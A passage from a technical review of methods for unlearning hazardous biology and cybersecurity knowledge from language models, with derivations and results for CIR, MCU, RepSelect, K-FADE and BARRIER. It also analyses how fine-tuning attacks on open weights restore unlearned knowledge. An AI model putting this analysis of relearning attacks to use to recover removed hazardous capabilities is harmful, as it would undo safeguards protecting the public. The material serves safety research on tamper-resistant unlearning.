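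Xu and colleagues also looked for permanent forgetting that leaves other abilities intact. They found a candidate by restricting gradient ascent to the weights rated most influential by an attribution method called WAGLE. In one run on Yi-6B, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 37.8 per cent, and training on retain text raised it only to 46.9 per cent. The PCA distance on the forget set fell from 11.8 to 9.0. Accuracy on the retain set had dropped by 9.6 points, so the edit was not very selective. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible" because they tested it only with retain text and unrelated text. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, and an attacker with some of the hazardous text could try the same here.

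## Mathematical accounts of why leading components recover first

Xiao and colleagues explain their measurements with one theorem that unlearning moves a model furthest along the components with the most variance, and another that further training reverses the movement along those components soonest. Sondej and colleagues argue instead that an attacker's update barely changes an edit that avoids the leading components. Both arguments simplify heavily and differ on what an attack does. A separate derivation, which considers only damage to the model's processing of harmless text, supports a similar choice of where to edit and requires weaker assumptions about where the hazardous knowledge lies.

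### How far unlearning moves each component

Let $h(x)$ be an MLP activation at token $x$, and let $J(x)$ contain its derivatives with respect to the model's weights $\theta$. A small change $\Delta\theta$ moves the activation by about $J(x)\Delta\theta$. Xiao and colleagues keep this linear approximation for the whole of unlearning and relearning, as neural tangent kernel theory does for very wide networks. One training step on token $x_t$ with learning rate $\eta$ then moves the activation at any other token $x'$ by

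$$\Delta h(x') = -\eta\, J(x')J(x_t)^{\top} g(x_t) \approx -\eta\kappa\, g(x_t)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the unlearning loss with respect to $h$. The second step replaces the product of the two $J$ matrices, the kernel, with a constant $\kappa$ times the identity matrix. After that, movement along component $v_k$ depends only on how large $g$ tends to be along $v_k$.

A lemma supplies that size. If the loss pulls each activation towards an unrelated target, $g$ is the activation minus the target, so $g$ varies most where the activations do. For gradient ascent and NPO, whose losses depend on the model's predictions, Xiao and colleagues linearise $g$ around the average activation and argue that training has aligned the later layers with the leading components. Adding up many independent steps gives their first theorem:

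$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle^2\big] \propto \sigma_k^2 + O(\tau^2)$$

Here $h_o$ and $h_u$ are the activations before and after unlearning, $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, and $\tau^2$ is a noise term much smaller than $\sigma_1^2$. The left side is a squared distance, so a component with 100 times the variance moves only 10 times as far. The Change Ratio uses absolute distances, so it should follow the standard deviations, which vary less across components than the explained variance that Xiao and colleagues compare it with.

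The constant kernel is hard to accept literally because it implies that a training step moves every token's activation by the same vector, whether the token is a pathogen's name or a comma in a recipe. No unlearning method could then be selective. Xiao and colleagues use the constant kernel only to show the scaling, and they expect the result to hold when the kernel is slightly non-constant.

The lemma also fits RMU poorly. RMU pushes every token towards one fixed random vector, multiplied by a scale that the researcher chooses. The lemma assumes the noise term is small, but a large scale makes it large. The push also has the same direction at every step, so its squared effect grows with the square of the number of steps, whereas it would grow only in proportion to that number if the steps were independent. The measured changes under RMU still follow the leading components, so something outside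 the proof must contribute to the pattern.

For gradient ascent and NPO, the alignment is plausible but unproven. Xiao and colleagues offer an inequality in case it fails, but it only limits how small the gradient's variances can be. It doesn't show that the largest variances lie along the leading activation components.

### How fast an attack reverses the change

A single linear layer shows why variance might set the speed of recovery. Suppose the correct weights are $W^*$ and unlearning has left an error $E = W - W^*$. The attacker trains with a squared-error loss on text whose activations have covariance $\Sigma$. The gradient is $E\Sigma$, so one step replaces $E$ with $E(I - \eta\Sigma)$, and the error along component $v_k$ shrinks by the factor $1 - \eta\sigma_k^2$. The correction depends on variance because, in a rarely active direction, the wrong weight causes only a small output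 error, and the gradient multiplies that error by the same small activation.

The second theorem has this form. After $T$ steps of relearning,

$$\text{Recovery Ratio}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

with a constant $c$ that includes the learning rate. If $c\sigma_k^2T = 3$ for a leading component, the attack reverses 95 per cent of the change along it. A component with a hundredth of the variance has an exponent of 0.03 and recovers by 3 per cent. To bring it to 95 per cent as well, the attacker would have to train 100 times as long.

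The proof skips a step: it does not show that the loss curves more sharply along the leading components, which is necessary for the recovery rate to depend on variance. Under the constant kernel, if the relearning gradient were just the distance from the original activation, every component would recover at the same rate, because a component that had moved ten times as far would also get a gradient ten times as large. A standard result gives reason to expect the sharper curvature. For a next-token loss, the average curvature equals the covariance of the gradients when the target tokens are sampled from the model's own predictions. If that covariance is proportional to $\sigma_k^2$, as the lemma states, the curvature is too.

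In an appendix on CIR, the method of Sondej and Yang, Xiao and colleagues use this link between curvature and gradients explicitly and apply it to weights rather than activations. Let $\alpha_i$ be the mean squared activation along input direction $i$ on the attacker's text, and $\beta_j$ the mean squared output gradient along output direction $j$. The curvature for a weight change that connects the two is approximately $\alpha_i\beta_j$, and the part of the edit that remains after $T$ steps is

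$$(1 - \eta\,\alpha_i\beta_j)^T \approx \exp(-\eta\,\alpha_i\beta_j\,T)$$

Removing leading directions on both sides has a large effect because the factors multiply. If CIR's filters cut the largest remaining $\alpha_i$ and the largest remaining $\beta_j$ each to a tenth of its value, the curvature falls to a hundredth. This is the same hundredfold difference in curvature that separated 95 per cent recovery from 3 per cent above.

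This version assumes that the original weights minimise the attacker's loss, the curvature stays fixed and the attacker uses plain gradient descent. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that recovery time depends on both the information the model has lost and the geometry of the attacker's gradient descent, so a formula with a fixed $c$ cannot guarantee slow recovery.

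Both versions also require the attacker's text to share its leading components with the forget set. This is reasonable for the WMDP experiments, where the attacker trains on sentences that the same model wrote about facts from the same benchmark, but less certain for other text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the first ten components explain a share of the variance 4.3 times as large in the forget set as in the retain set. If the two sets have equal total variance and the edit also raised the loss on harmless biology text, then by the formula, training on harmless text would restore about half of a leading component in the number of steps that training on hazardous text takes to restore 95 per cent of it.

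The theorem predicts that plotting $-\ln(1-\text{Recovery Ratio}_k)$ against $\sigma_k^2$ gives a straight line through the origin, with a slope that doubles when the attack lasts twice as long. No one has tested this. Xiao and colleagues show only that recovery falls as variance falls, which many other mechanisms could also produce.

Taken alone, the theorem also implies that a patient attacker eventually recovers everything. Xiao and colleagues therefore add an argument about noise. It uses $\rho_k$, the share of a component's variance that context explains. In a batch of $B$ samples, the ratio of useful signal to noise in the relearning gradient is about

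$$\sqrt{\frac{B\,\rho_k}{1-\rho_k}}$$

With 16 samples, the ratio is 12 when $\rho_k$ is 0.9 and 0.4 when it is 0.01. The paper concludes that no amount of training on related text can reliably restore the low-variance components. This would follow if $\rho_k$ were zero, but at 0.01, averaging over 400 samples raises the ratio to 2, so the protection would depend on how much related text the attacker has. Repeating the same sentences for more epochs adds no independent samples.

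### How much of an attack can touch the edit

The proposition of Sondej and colleagues has nothing to do with speed. Let $G$ be the weight gradient on the forget set, with singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, and let $P_\perp$ project onto the input directions outside its first $k$ right singular vectors. Suppose that an unlearning edit acts only on those remaining directions, and that the attacker's update is a multiple of the forget gradient, $\Delta W_{\text{atk}} = cG$. The share of the attack that falls in the edited subspace is then

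$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_{\text{atk}}P_\perp\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W_{\text{atk}}\rVert_F^2} = \frac{\sum_{i>k}s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The proof is short because projecting $G$ deletes its first $k$ singular directions and leaves the others unchanged. For example, with singular values 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1 and $k = 2$, the squares outside the first two directions sum to 6 out of a total of 131, so only 4.6 per cent of the attack falls in the directions that contain the edit.

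This result depends almost entirely on the assumption about the attacker. $G$ describes the model before the edit, but the attacker starts from the edited model, where the loss on the forgotten facts is higher and the gradient has changed. Under the curvature model of Xiao and colleagues, if the original weights minimise the attacker's loss, the attack's gradient at the edited model is $\Sigma_g\,\Delta W_{\text{unl}}\,\Sigma_a$, where $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the mean outer products of the activations and of the output gradients on the attacker's text. If the leading directions also match, this gradient acts only on the input directions that the edit changed, and the overlap is 100 per cent instead of 4.6 per cent. The attack's updates then directly oppose the edit, which lasts for a while only because those updates are small.

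A real attack probably lies between these two cases. One epoch of adapter training on the biology forget set reduced the original Llama-3.1-8B's loss from 3.42 to 2.64, so the original weights were not close to a minimum for this text. An attacker's first training steps would teach the model the format and vocabulary of the sentences as well as the missing facts, and the part of the update that teaches format and vocabulary may well resemble $G$.

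The measured concentration is also much weaker than in the numerical example, since about two thirds of the attack's analysed update on Llama-3.1-8B lies outside the first 50 components. Sondej and colleagues have not reported how much of an attack lies outside the 512 directions that RepSelect damps. The overlap must shrink as $k$ grows, but the space left for the edit shrinks too, and both are zero when $k$ equals the full dimension.

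RepSelect also does not remove the leading directions completely, although the proposition treats them all as zero. In the example with $k = 2$, the two-sided damping described earlier shrinks the first singular value from 10 to 2.5 and leaves the second at 5. After this, the two leading directions still account for 84 per cent of the edit's squared size. With 512 directions and a steep spectrum, the strongest ones nearly vanish, but those near the 512th hardly change.

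Sondej and colleagues extend the argument to attackers who use LoRA, whose update acts on at most $r$ input directions. They reason that training aligns these with the directions of highest variance, so if $r \le k$ the attack falls entirely within the first $k$ components and does not affect the edit. But low rank limits the number of directions, not where they point, and in 4,096 dimensions a random starting direction has on average 87.5 per cent of its squared length outside any given 512-dimensional subspace. Their own elicitation adapter is also evidence against the claim, because the fraction of its norm in the first 50 components was barely above that of an even spread, whereas their argument with $k = 50$ implies 100 per cent.

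### Restoring behaviour without undoing the edit

An attacker who wants the model to answer correctly again may not need to remove the edit from the weights. In the two-token example used earlier, the hazardous activations were $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and an edit to the second coordinate alone changed their outputs by multiples of $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$. An attacker who changes only the weights on the first coordinate can cancel the change for the first token exactly. This restores that token's original output, even though the attacker's change has zero overlap with the edited subspace.

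The same repair moves the second token's output twice as far from its original value and also disturbs a harmless token at $(3,0)$. Changing the model along leading directions that many facts share is therefore an imprecise way to restore one of them. A deep model gives the attacker more options, because changes in earlier layers can alter the activations so that the two tokens also differ along the first coordinate. The proposition applies to one matrix with the rest of the model fixed, so it does not rule this out.

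One experiment suggests that fine-tuning recovers unlearned facts mainly by routes other than undoing the edit. After RepSelect had unlearned the biology facts in Llama-3.1-8B, the answer probability was 2.0 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 3.8 per cent, but when Sondej and colleagues confined the attack to low-variance directions, where RepSelect makes its edits, it reached only 2.7 per cent. If recovery came mainly from undoing the edit, the confined attack should have done at least as well. Larger steps did not help the confined attack, although they should have if the problem were slow progress along low-curvature directions. The differences are about a percentage point on one model and one dataset, and the attacker had to estimate the low-variance directions from its own data, so they may not match the edited ones closely.

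### Weighing forgetting against retain damage

The case for avoiding busy directions doesn't have to mention an attacker. In an appendix, Sondej and colleagues ask which small weight change raises the forget loss most for a given effect on retain text. To first order, a change $\Delta W$ raises the forget loss by $\langle G, \Delta W\rangle$, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. At a retain token with activation $a$ and output gradient $g$, it changes the loss by $g^{\top}\Delta W a$. If $a$ and $g$ are independent, the average square of this change is

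$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g^{\top}\Delta W\,a)^2\big] = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_g\,\Delta W\,\Sigma_a\,\Delta W^{\top}\big)$$

where $\Sigma_a = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$ and $\Sigma_g = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$ now describe the retain text. These are covariances with the mean left in.

To maximise the forgetting while holding the damage fixed, introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ and set the derivative with respect to $\Delta W$ to zero. This gives $G = \mu\,\Sigma_g\,\Delta W\,\Sigma_a$, and therefore

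$$\Delta W \propto \Sigma_g^{-1}\,G\,\Sigma_a^{-1}$$

The part of the forget gradient that connects input direction $i$ with output direction $j$ is divided by the retain variance along both.

The weight gradient from the two-token example, $\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\6&2\end{pmatrix}$, shows the effect. Let all output directions matter equally and the retain activations have a mean square of 1 along the second coordinate. The table gives the rise in forget loss per unit of root-mean-square retain damage, for two possible values of the retain activations' mean square along the shared first coordinate.

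| Edit | Shared coordinate has mean square 9 | Shared coordinate has mean square 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forget gradient | 2.98 | 0.90 |
| Shared coordinate removed | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Divided by retain variance | 3.46 | 2.17 |

Removing the shared coordinate from the gradient is nearly optimal when that coordinate is very active on retain text, and the plain gradient does badly in that case. If the coordinate is only moderately active, removing it is worse than using the plain gradient, because the coordinate also contains most of the forget gradient. The value of editing along a direction is its squared forget gradient divided by its retain variance, so a leading component should get a smaller edit, but not necessarily none.

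This reasoning does not require low-variance directions to be specific to hazardous text, and the variance measurements give little evidence that they are. It can make sense to edit a direction that carries ordinary biology if the model rarely uses it on retain text and the forget gradient along it is large enough. A direction full of hazardous content gets a smaller edit if the model relies on it heavily for harmless text.

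The derivation also explains why the variant of RepSelect that Sondej and colleagues now recommend divides by squared singular values. If the output gradients at different tokens are unrelated, the SVD of the retain set's weight gradient approximates uncentred PCA of the retain activations, and its squared singular values are roughly proportional to the retain variances. The main experiments divide by the unsquared values, which damps each side by only the square root of the derived factor, even with directions from the retain set. The recommended variant applies its weighting only to the first $k$ directions.

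### Gauss-Newton unlearning

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) starts from the whole model and derives the same formula. It maximises a forget objective subject to a limit on the KL divergence, which measures how much the edited model's next-token predictions differ from the original's on retain text. This divergence is zero before the edit and cannot be negative, so its first-order change is zero. For a small parameter change $\delta\theta$, the divergence is about $\tfrac12\,\delta\theta^{\top}F\,\delta\theta$, where $F$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, so the best direction is $F^{-1}$ times the forget gradient.

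$F$ has one row for every weight in the model, so it is far too large to store or invert. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) treats each weight matrix separately and assumes that activations and output gradients are independent. The block of $F$ for one weight matrix then becomes the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$. Inverting these and applying them to the forget gradient gives $\Sigma_g^{-1}G\,\Sigma_a^{-1}$ again. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma_a$ are the principal components of the uncentred retain activations, so this is a form of PCA-based unlearning that reweights every component instead of choosing a cutoff.

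The independence assumption can fail, for instance if activations along one direction are large mainly at tokens where the output gradient is also large. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature of each input-output pair directly, in another pass over the retain text. McKinney and colleagues also add a small constant to the curvature before inverting it, to prevent huge steps along directions the model barely uses on the retain text. They fit the curvature on retain text alone because including the forget set generally made the edits less specific.

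They tested the method, K-FADE, on the chat model Zephyr-7B, with eight steps that changed the up and down projections in layers 3 to 6. They compared it with RMU and with ELM, which steers the model's predictions while penalising loss of fluency.

| Model | Biology accuracy | Cybersecurity accuracy | General knowledge (MMLU) | KL divergence on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
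| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

At about the same level of forgetting, K-FADE changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions roughly half as much as RMU did. This supports a direct prediction of the retain-weighted derivation, although the three methods also differ in their forget losses.

The side effects depended on the retain text. For the biology steps, McKinney and colleagues estimated the curvature from WikiText, which contains little specialist biology. Changing directions that signal cell biology or virology would then appear to do little harm, and the largest disturbances did occur on cell biology, virology and genetics, where the model sometimes produced gibberish.

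McKinney and colleagues report that fine-tuning on various datasets weakened the unlearning despite its low disruption. They suggest reapplying the stored update afterwards, but this does not protect published weights. The retain-weighted formula minimises curvature on retain text, whereas the speed of relearning depends on curvature on the attacker's text. An edit with low curvature on retain text therefore resists relearning only to the extent that the two kinds of text use the same directions.

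## Unlearning methods built on the components

Researchers sought narrower unlearning edits before they used PCA to make them. Sondej's 2025 progress report, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, found that unlearning spread from one capital city to another, and took this as evidence that ordinary edits affect too much at once. The MUDMAN filter, from the same year, was an attempt to narrow the edit weight by weight. Most other methods damage the model first and then train on retain text to repair it. Sondej and Yang consider this repair slow and expensive because pre-training has already tuned the weights finely. After testing masks, they moved the filter from the weights to the vectors that produce each update.

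### CIR: projecting out common directions

Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, works as follows for each trained MLP matrix:

1. Run the forget set through the model and store every token's activation and output gradient.
2. At the end of the pass, compute the mean and the principal components of both collections.
3. On the next pass, remove the mean direction from each activation, then the first 24 components. Remove the mean direction and 36 components from each output gradient.
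4. Multiply the filtered vectors to form the weight update, rescale it to a fixed length and apply it.
5. Recompute the components after each pass.

For an activation $a$ with mean direction $\hat m$ and components $v_i$, the filter is

$$a' = a - (a\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{24}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

The component counts of 24 and 36 come from grid searches in which anything from 12 to 48 worked about equally well. Both are small compared with the 4,096 input directions of a gate projection. In the tiered measurements on layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first 24 components hold roughly 26 per cent of the forget set's variance, so about three quarters of that variance would pass through the filter.

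The order of the two subtractions matters if the mean is not perpendicular to the components. For example, with $\hat m = (1, 0)$, a single component $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation $(5, 1)$, removing the mean direction leaves $(0, 1)$. Removing $v$ from that gives $(-0.48, 0.36)$, which points partly along the mean direction again. Making the directions perpendicular before removing them would prevent this.

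### The MLP-breaking loss

CIR can filter the updates of any unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang first tried losses on the model's final token scores, and the best of these pushed the correct token's score down to zero. The model could then no longer produce a harmful answer from memory, but it could still pick the answer out in multiple-choice questions. Losses on internal vectors removed both abilities.

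They therefore adapted Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that reduces the cosine similarity between the current and the original residual stream until it reaches zero. Their version compares MLP outputs and uses the dot product:

$$L = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h\cdot h_o)}{\bar n^2}$$

Here $h$ is the current MLP output at a token, $h_o$ is the original model's output there, and $\bar n$ is the average length of the original outputs. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the loss has no further effect once the two vectors are perpendicular. Dividing by $\bar n^2$ keeps later layers, whose outputs are longer, from dominating the loss.

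Training can lower cosine similarity without removing any of the original content. Suppose the original output is $(1, 0)$ and training adds $(0, 10)$ to it. The cosine falls from 1 to about 0.1, although the original component is unchanged. The dot product stays at 1, and training can lower it only by removing the original content. Adding a large random vector can also disrupt later layers, and Sondej and Yang observed that cosine losses tend to make activations longer.

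This growth occurs because cosine similarity depends only on the direction of $h$, so its gradient is perpendicular to $h$, and a step perpendicular to a vector always lengthens it. The gradient is also zero at the start of training, when $h$ equals $h_o$ and the cosine is at its maximum. The dot-product loss pushes along $-h_o$ from the first step, and in their comparison it disrupted the model much less for the same amount of unlearning.

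Sondej and Yang apply the loss in layers 6 to 12 of the model's 32, where it worked best. This also saves computation, because the forget text doesn't have to go through the remaining 20 layers. They skip the marker at the start of every text, since changing the model's response to it would affect harmless text too. A second loss penalises changes to the residual stream on retain text.

### Minor Component Unlearning: a projection inside the loss

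Xiao and colleagues' Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the leading components from the activation before computing the loss, so changes along those components don't affect the loss. CIR instead computes the loss on complete activations and then filters the vectors that form the update.

They define an operator $P_\perp$ that subtracts an activation's projections onto the mean direction and the first $K-1$ components. If $h(t)$ is the hidden vector at token $t$, $u$ is RMU's random target vector and $c$ is its scale, the MCU version of the RMU loss is

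$$L_{\text{RMU-MCU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert P_\perp h(t) - c\,u\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Xiao and colleagues give the gradient of the loss at the hidden vector $h$ as proportional to $P_\perp h - c\,u$, which can have a component along the removed directions because $u$ is random. If the removed directions are perpendicular to one another, differentiating through the projection instead gives $2P_\perp(h - c\,u)$, which has no component along them.

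The operator as written is not a true projection when the mean is not perpendicular to the components, because it computes every overlap from the original vector and subtracts them all at once. In the example used for CIR, it turns $(5, 1)$ into $(-2.28, -2.04)$, whereas removing both directions exactly would give $(0, 0)$.

Even a perfectly clean gradient at $h$ does not confine the model's movement to low-variance directions, because training changes weights and not $h$ itself. Let the MLP's down projection be

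$$W_{\text{down}} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and let the first output coordinate be the leading component. The loss gives the gradient $g = (0, 1)$, with nothing along that component. A step on $W_{\text{down}}$ itself moves the output only along $g$. But a step on the gate or up projection changes the vector that enters $W_{\text{down}}$. The gradient there is $W_{\text{down}}^{\top}g = (1, 1)$, and a small movement in that direction changes the output by a multiple of $W_{\text{down}}(1, 1)^{\top} = (3, 2)^{\top}$. Most of the movement is now along the leading component, although the loss never asked for it.

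Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the parameter update may leave the low-variance subspace. They claim that the projection removes the leading directions from the covariance of the gradient at $h$, and both of their theorems depend on this covariance. As the example shows, the theorems therefore rely heavily on the constant-kernel assumption, which rules out this kind of mixing.

MCU also leaves the activations entering each weight matrix unfiltered. In the two-token example, the activations were $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ and the output gradients $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$. Removing only the first output coordinate gives the update

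$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 6 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

which moves the output for the harmless token $(3, 0)$ by a multiple of $(0, 18)$. Filtering the activations as well leaves that token alone. The results on general knowledge fit this picture. On the cybersecurity data, RMU with MCU lowered accuracy on the MMLU test from 65.1 to 49.3 per cent. With CIR added, accuracy stayed at 64.7 per cent, with slightly less forgetting.

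Xiao and colleagues also apply the projection in the MLP-breaking loss, replacing both $h$ and $h_o$ with their projected versions. In the last layer to which the loss applies, this has almost the same effect as CIR's filter on output gradients. The gradient reaching the down projection there is $h_o$ divided by a constant, so both methods remove the leading components of the original outputs. They differ more in earlier layers, which also receive gradients from later layers, because CIR filters those gradients and MCU does not.

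A possible weakness of the projected version is that the tokens with the least distinctive content could receive the largest gradients, because Xiao and colleagues divide each token's loss by the squared length of its own projected output. If the removed directions account for 99 per cent of an output's squared length, the gradient is ten times as long as it would be without the projection.

### RepSelect: damping one accumulated gradient

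RepSelect makes a single update instead of CIR's many small ones. Sondej and colleagues sum the weight gradient $G$ over the whole forget set with the temporary LoRA adapter switched on. They then discard the adapter and compute the first $k = 512$ singular values $\lambda_i$ and singular vectors of $G$ for each matrix. Finally, they damp $G$ along those directions and subtract a multiple of the result from the weights.

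They call the damping a soft collapse. On the input side it changes each activation to

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is again the smallest of the $k$ singular values. They treat the output gradients in the same way, using the left singular vectors.

In practice they never touch the individual vectors. If the matrices $C_a$ and $C_g$ carry out the two collapses, then

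$$\sum_t (C_g g_t)(C_a a_t)^{\top} = C_g\,G\,C_a^{\top}$$

so collapsing the columns and rows of the finished gradient gives the same update as collapsing every activation and output gradient beforehand.

Three singular values show what the factor $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$ does to the update.

| Singular value | Factor | After damping one side | Squared factor | After damping both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
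| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Damping one side makes all three directions equally strong, and damping both sides reverses their order. $G$ is diagonal in its own singular basis, so for each direction, damping on either side multiplies the same singular value. Damping both sides by a factor is therefore the same as damping one side by that factor squared.

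This equivalence does not hold in the recommended variant, which takes its directions and squared factors from the retain set's gradient. The forget gradient can then connect an input direction that is common in harmless text with an output direction that is rare in such text. If their squared factors are 0.01 and 1, that part of the update shrinks to 1 per cent of its original size. A part connecting two common directions, each with a squared factor of 0.01, shrinks to 0.01 per cent.

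$k$ determines both how many directions the method damps and how strongly, because it sets $\lambda_{\min}$. With $k = 2$ in the example, $\lambda_{\min}$ would be 5 instead of 1, and the factors for the first two directions would be 0.5 and 1. The last of the $k$ directions always has a factor of 1, like all those after it, so the soft collapse has no abrupt boundary, unlike CIR's hard cut-off.

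A single update is also easy to tune, because Sondej and colleagues can store it and try it at different strengths without repeating the training. The main version uses harmless text only to choose the strength, which is set to limit the change on WikiText. They report that one run of RepSelect takes 5 to 20 minutes and that a baseline's hyperparameter search takes a median of about 5 hours, but that search includes 30 trials. When they put RepSelect through the same search, the median was 3.6 hours, against 4.9 for the baselines. A single step relies on a gradient measured at the original weights, and that gradient becomes less accurate as the step gets longer. Even so, their tests of longer runs found no consistent gain.

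### BARRIER: editing inside the leading subspace

Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026), in *BARRIER*, also apply SVD to centred forget activations, but they make their edits in the leading directions. They work with image classifiers and generators, from which they remove a class of pictures or the ability to produce nudity. They aim to limit how far a layer's response to other images can change.

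For a linear layer, let the columns of $V_f$ be the leading $k$ directions of the forget activations and those of $V_r$ the remaining ones. An activation $x$ has the coordinates $z_f = V_f^{\top}(x-\mu)$ and $z_r = V_r^{\top}(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the forget mean. Changing the weights by $\Delta W$ and the bias by $\Delta b$ changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta y = (\Delta W\mu + \Delta b) + \Delta W V_f z_f + \Delta W V_r z_r$$

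Miksa and colleagues penalise the term in the first bracket because it shifts the output for every image in the same way. They also penalise changes along the remaining directions, weighting the penalty for each direction by its singular value on the forget set. They allow changes along the leading directions for some activations and penalise them for others.

The method records the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the forget activations along each leading direction. Together these ranges form a box called the control region, where the penalty is never evaluated. The method then finds the smallest and largest values along each direction across the forget and retain activations. One protected box covers the space between the smallest values and the control region in every direction at once, and another covers the space between the control region and the largest values in the same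 way. Without retain data, the method extends the control region by a fixed margin.

Interval arithmetic gives the largest change in output over a whole protected box without sampling points from it. Suppose that, in each of two directions, the control region extends from −1 to 1 and the lower protected box extends from −3 to −1. If a weight update changes one output by $0.2z_1 - 0.1z_2$, the change over the lower box ranges from −0.5 to 0.1. The penalty adds the squares of these two limits, which gives 0.26. The upper box, from 1 to 3, adds another 0.26.

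The two boxes cover only a small part of the space around the control region. An activation at $(3, -3)$ lies in neither box, and its output changes by 0.9, more than anywhere inside them. With two directions, eight regions surround the control region, and the boxes cover two of them. With 64 directions, as in the nudity experiments, the boxes cover two of about $3\times10^{30}$ regions. Miksa and colleagues therefore call the boxes anchors and prove a weaker bound, which grows with distance from the forget mean, for every other activation.

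The control region is less free than its name suggests. A linear change cannot be large inside a box around the mean and small outside it, because it grows in proportion to distance. In the example, the output changes by at most 0.3 inside the control region. Miksa and colleagues prove that the squared change available there, per unit of penalty, is at most the largest value of

$$\left(\frac{F_j}{w_j}\right)^2$$

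where $F_j$ is half the width of the control region along direction $j$ and $w_j$ is the narrower of the two margins beside it. Editing is therefore cheapest where forget activations spread almost as far as all activations together.

The method erases the target by training the model to give wrong labels to the forget images. The penalty replaces any loss on retain images, and the method trains only the protected layers.

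| Task | Removal | Effect on other content |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 743 detections reduced to 17 | Image distance (FID) up from 14.10 to 16.61 |
| Nudity, Flux.1 | 605 detections reduced to 171 | FID up from 21.32 to 31.11 |
| One class, Tiny-ImageNet classifier | Test accuracy on the class from 90.30% to 0% | Test accuracy on the rest from 90.24% to 90.29% |
| Aeroplanes, CIFAR-10 generator | 95.20% of requests produce something else | 98.62% of other requests still produce the right class |
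| Single classes, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 79.60% on average, from 33% to 100% | Average FID of 9.14 |
| Random 10% of CIFAR-10 training images | 0.53% misclassified, against 5.24% after retraining without them | Test accuracy of 94.94% |

FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of a reference set, so lower is better. In both nudity comparisons, BARRIER had the highest FID of all methods with a reported value. Miksa and colleagues attribute this to a general shift in appearance. A separate score for how well the images match their prompts fell by only 0.95 points on Stable Diffusion and 0.03 on Flux.1.

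The method works well when the forget set is a distinct class and hardly at all when it is a random sample. Miksa and colleagues attribute this to random images not gathering in a compact region, which leaves thin margins and little room to edit. But by their theorem, thin margins allow more change per unit of penalty, so the explanation is incomplete. They explain the weak results on some single classes, such as chain saws at 33 per cent, in the same way, but do not report the margins for each class.

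Their ablations suggest that the boxes matter less than the choice of subspace. When they dropped the box penalties on the aeroplane task and left the 32 leading forget directions unrestricted, removal rose to 99 per cent and accuracy on the other classes rose to 99.4 per cent, although FID worsened from 12.02 to 17.76. Unrestricted edits along these directions therefore did not destroy the other classes, at least in a small image generator.

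### Where the two choices conflict

BARRIER and the language-model methods all limit edits along the mean activation. CIR and MCU remove the mean from the edit, RepSelect damps the leading singular vectors that capture most of it, and BARRIER penalises any change to the layer's response to it. In the two-token example, BARRIER with one leading direction would hold the output for the mean activation, $(3, 0)$, fixed and edit along $(0, 1)$, the same direction that remains after setting the shared coordinate to zero.

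For the same layer and forget set, CIR would remove the 24 centred directions with the most variance from an edit, whereas BARRIER would direct the edit into the top 16 to 64. BARRIER penalises changes along the remaining directions but weights the penalty by their singular values, which leaves some room for changes along those with the least variance. A change along a direction with singular value 5 is penalised 2,500 times as heavily as an equal change along one with singular value 0.1, so the directions that MCU favours are nearly unprotected.

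Part of the disagreement comes from which data each method uses to choose what to protect. CIR and the main version of RepSelect protect whatever is common in the forget set, without checking whether it also appears in harmless text. BARRIER compares the spread of forget activations with the spread of forget and retain activations together, and the recommended variant of RepSelect also uses retain text. BARRIER and this variant would therefore permit a large edit along a direction that varies strongly on the forget set and hardly at all on the retain set.

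A conflict remains over directions along which the forget and retain sets both vary strongly. The recommended variant of RepSelect damps these directions because harmless text depends on them. BARRIER leaves thin margins along them and permits the edit, and Miksa and colleagues accept that effective erasure then causes some degradation. The leading components of hazardous biology text are mostly such directions, since they have the most variance in both sets. BARRIER was also least reliable on image classes that share features with many others, and a few hundred hazardous facts within a large harmless field resemble such a class more than one with distinct features.

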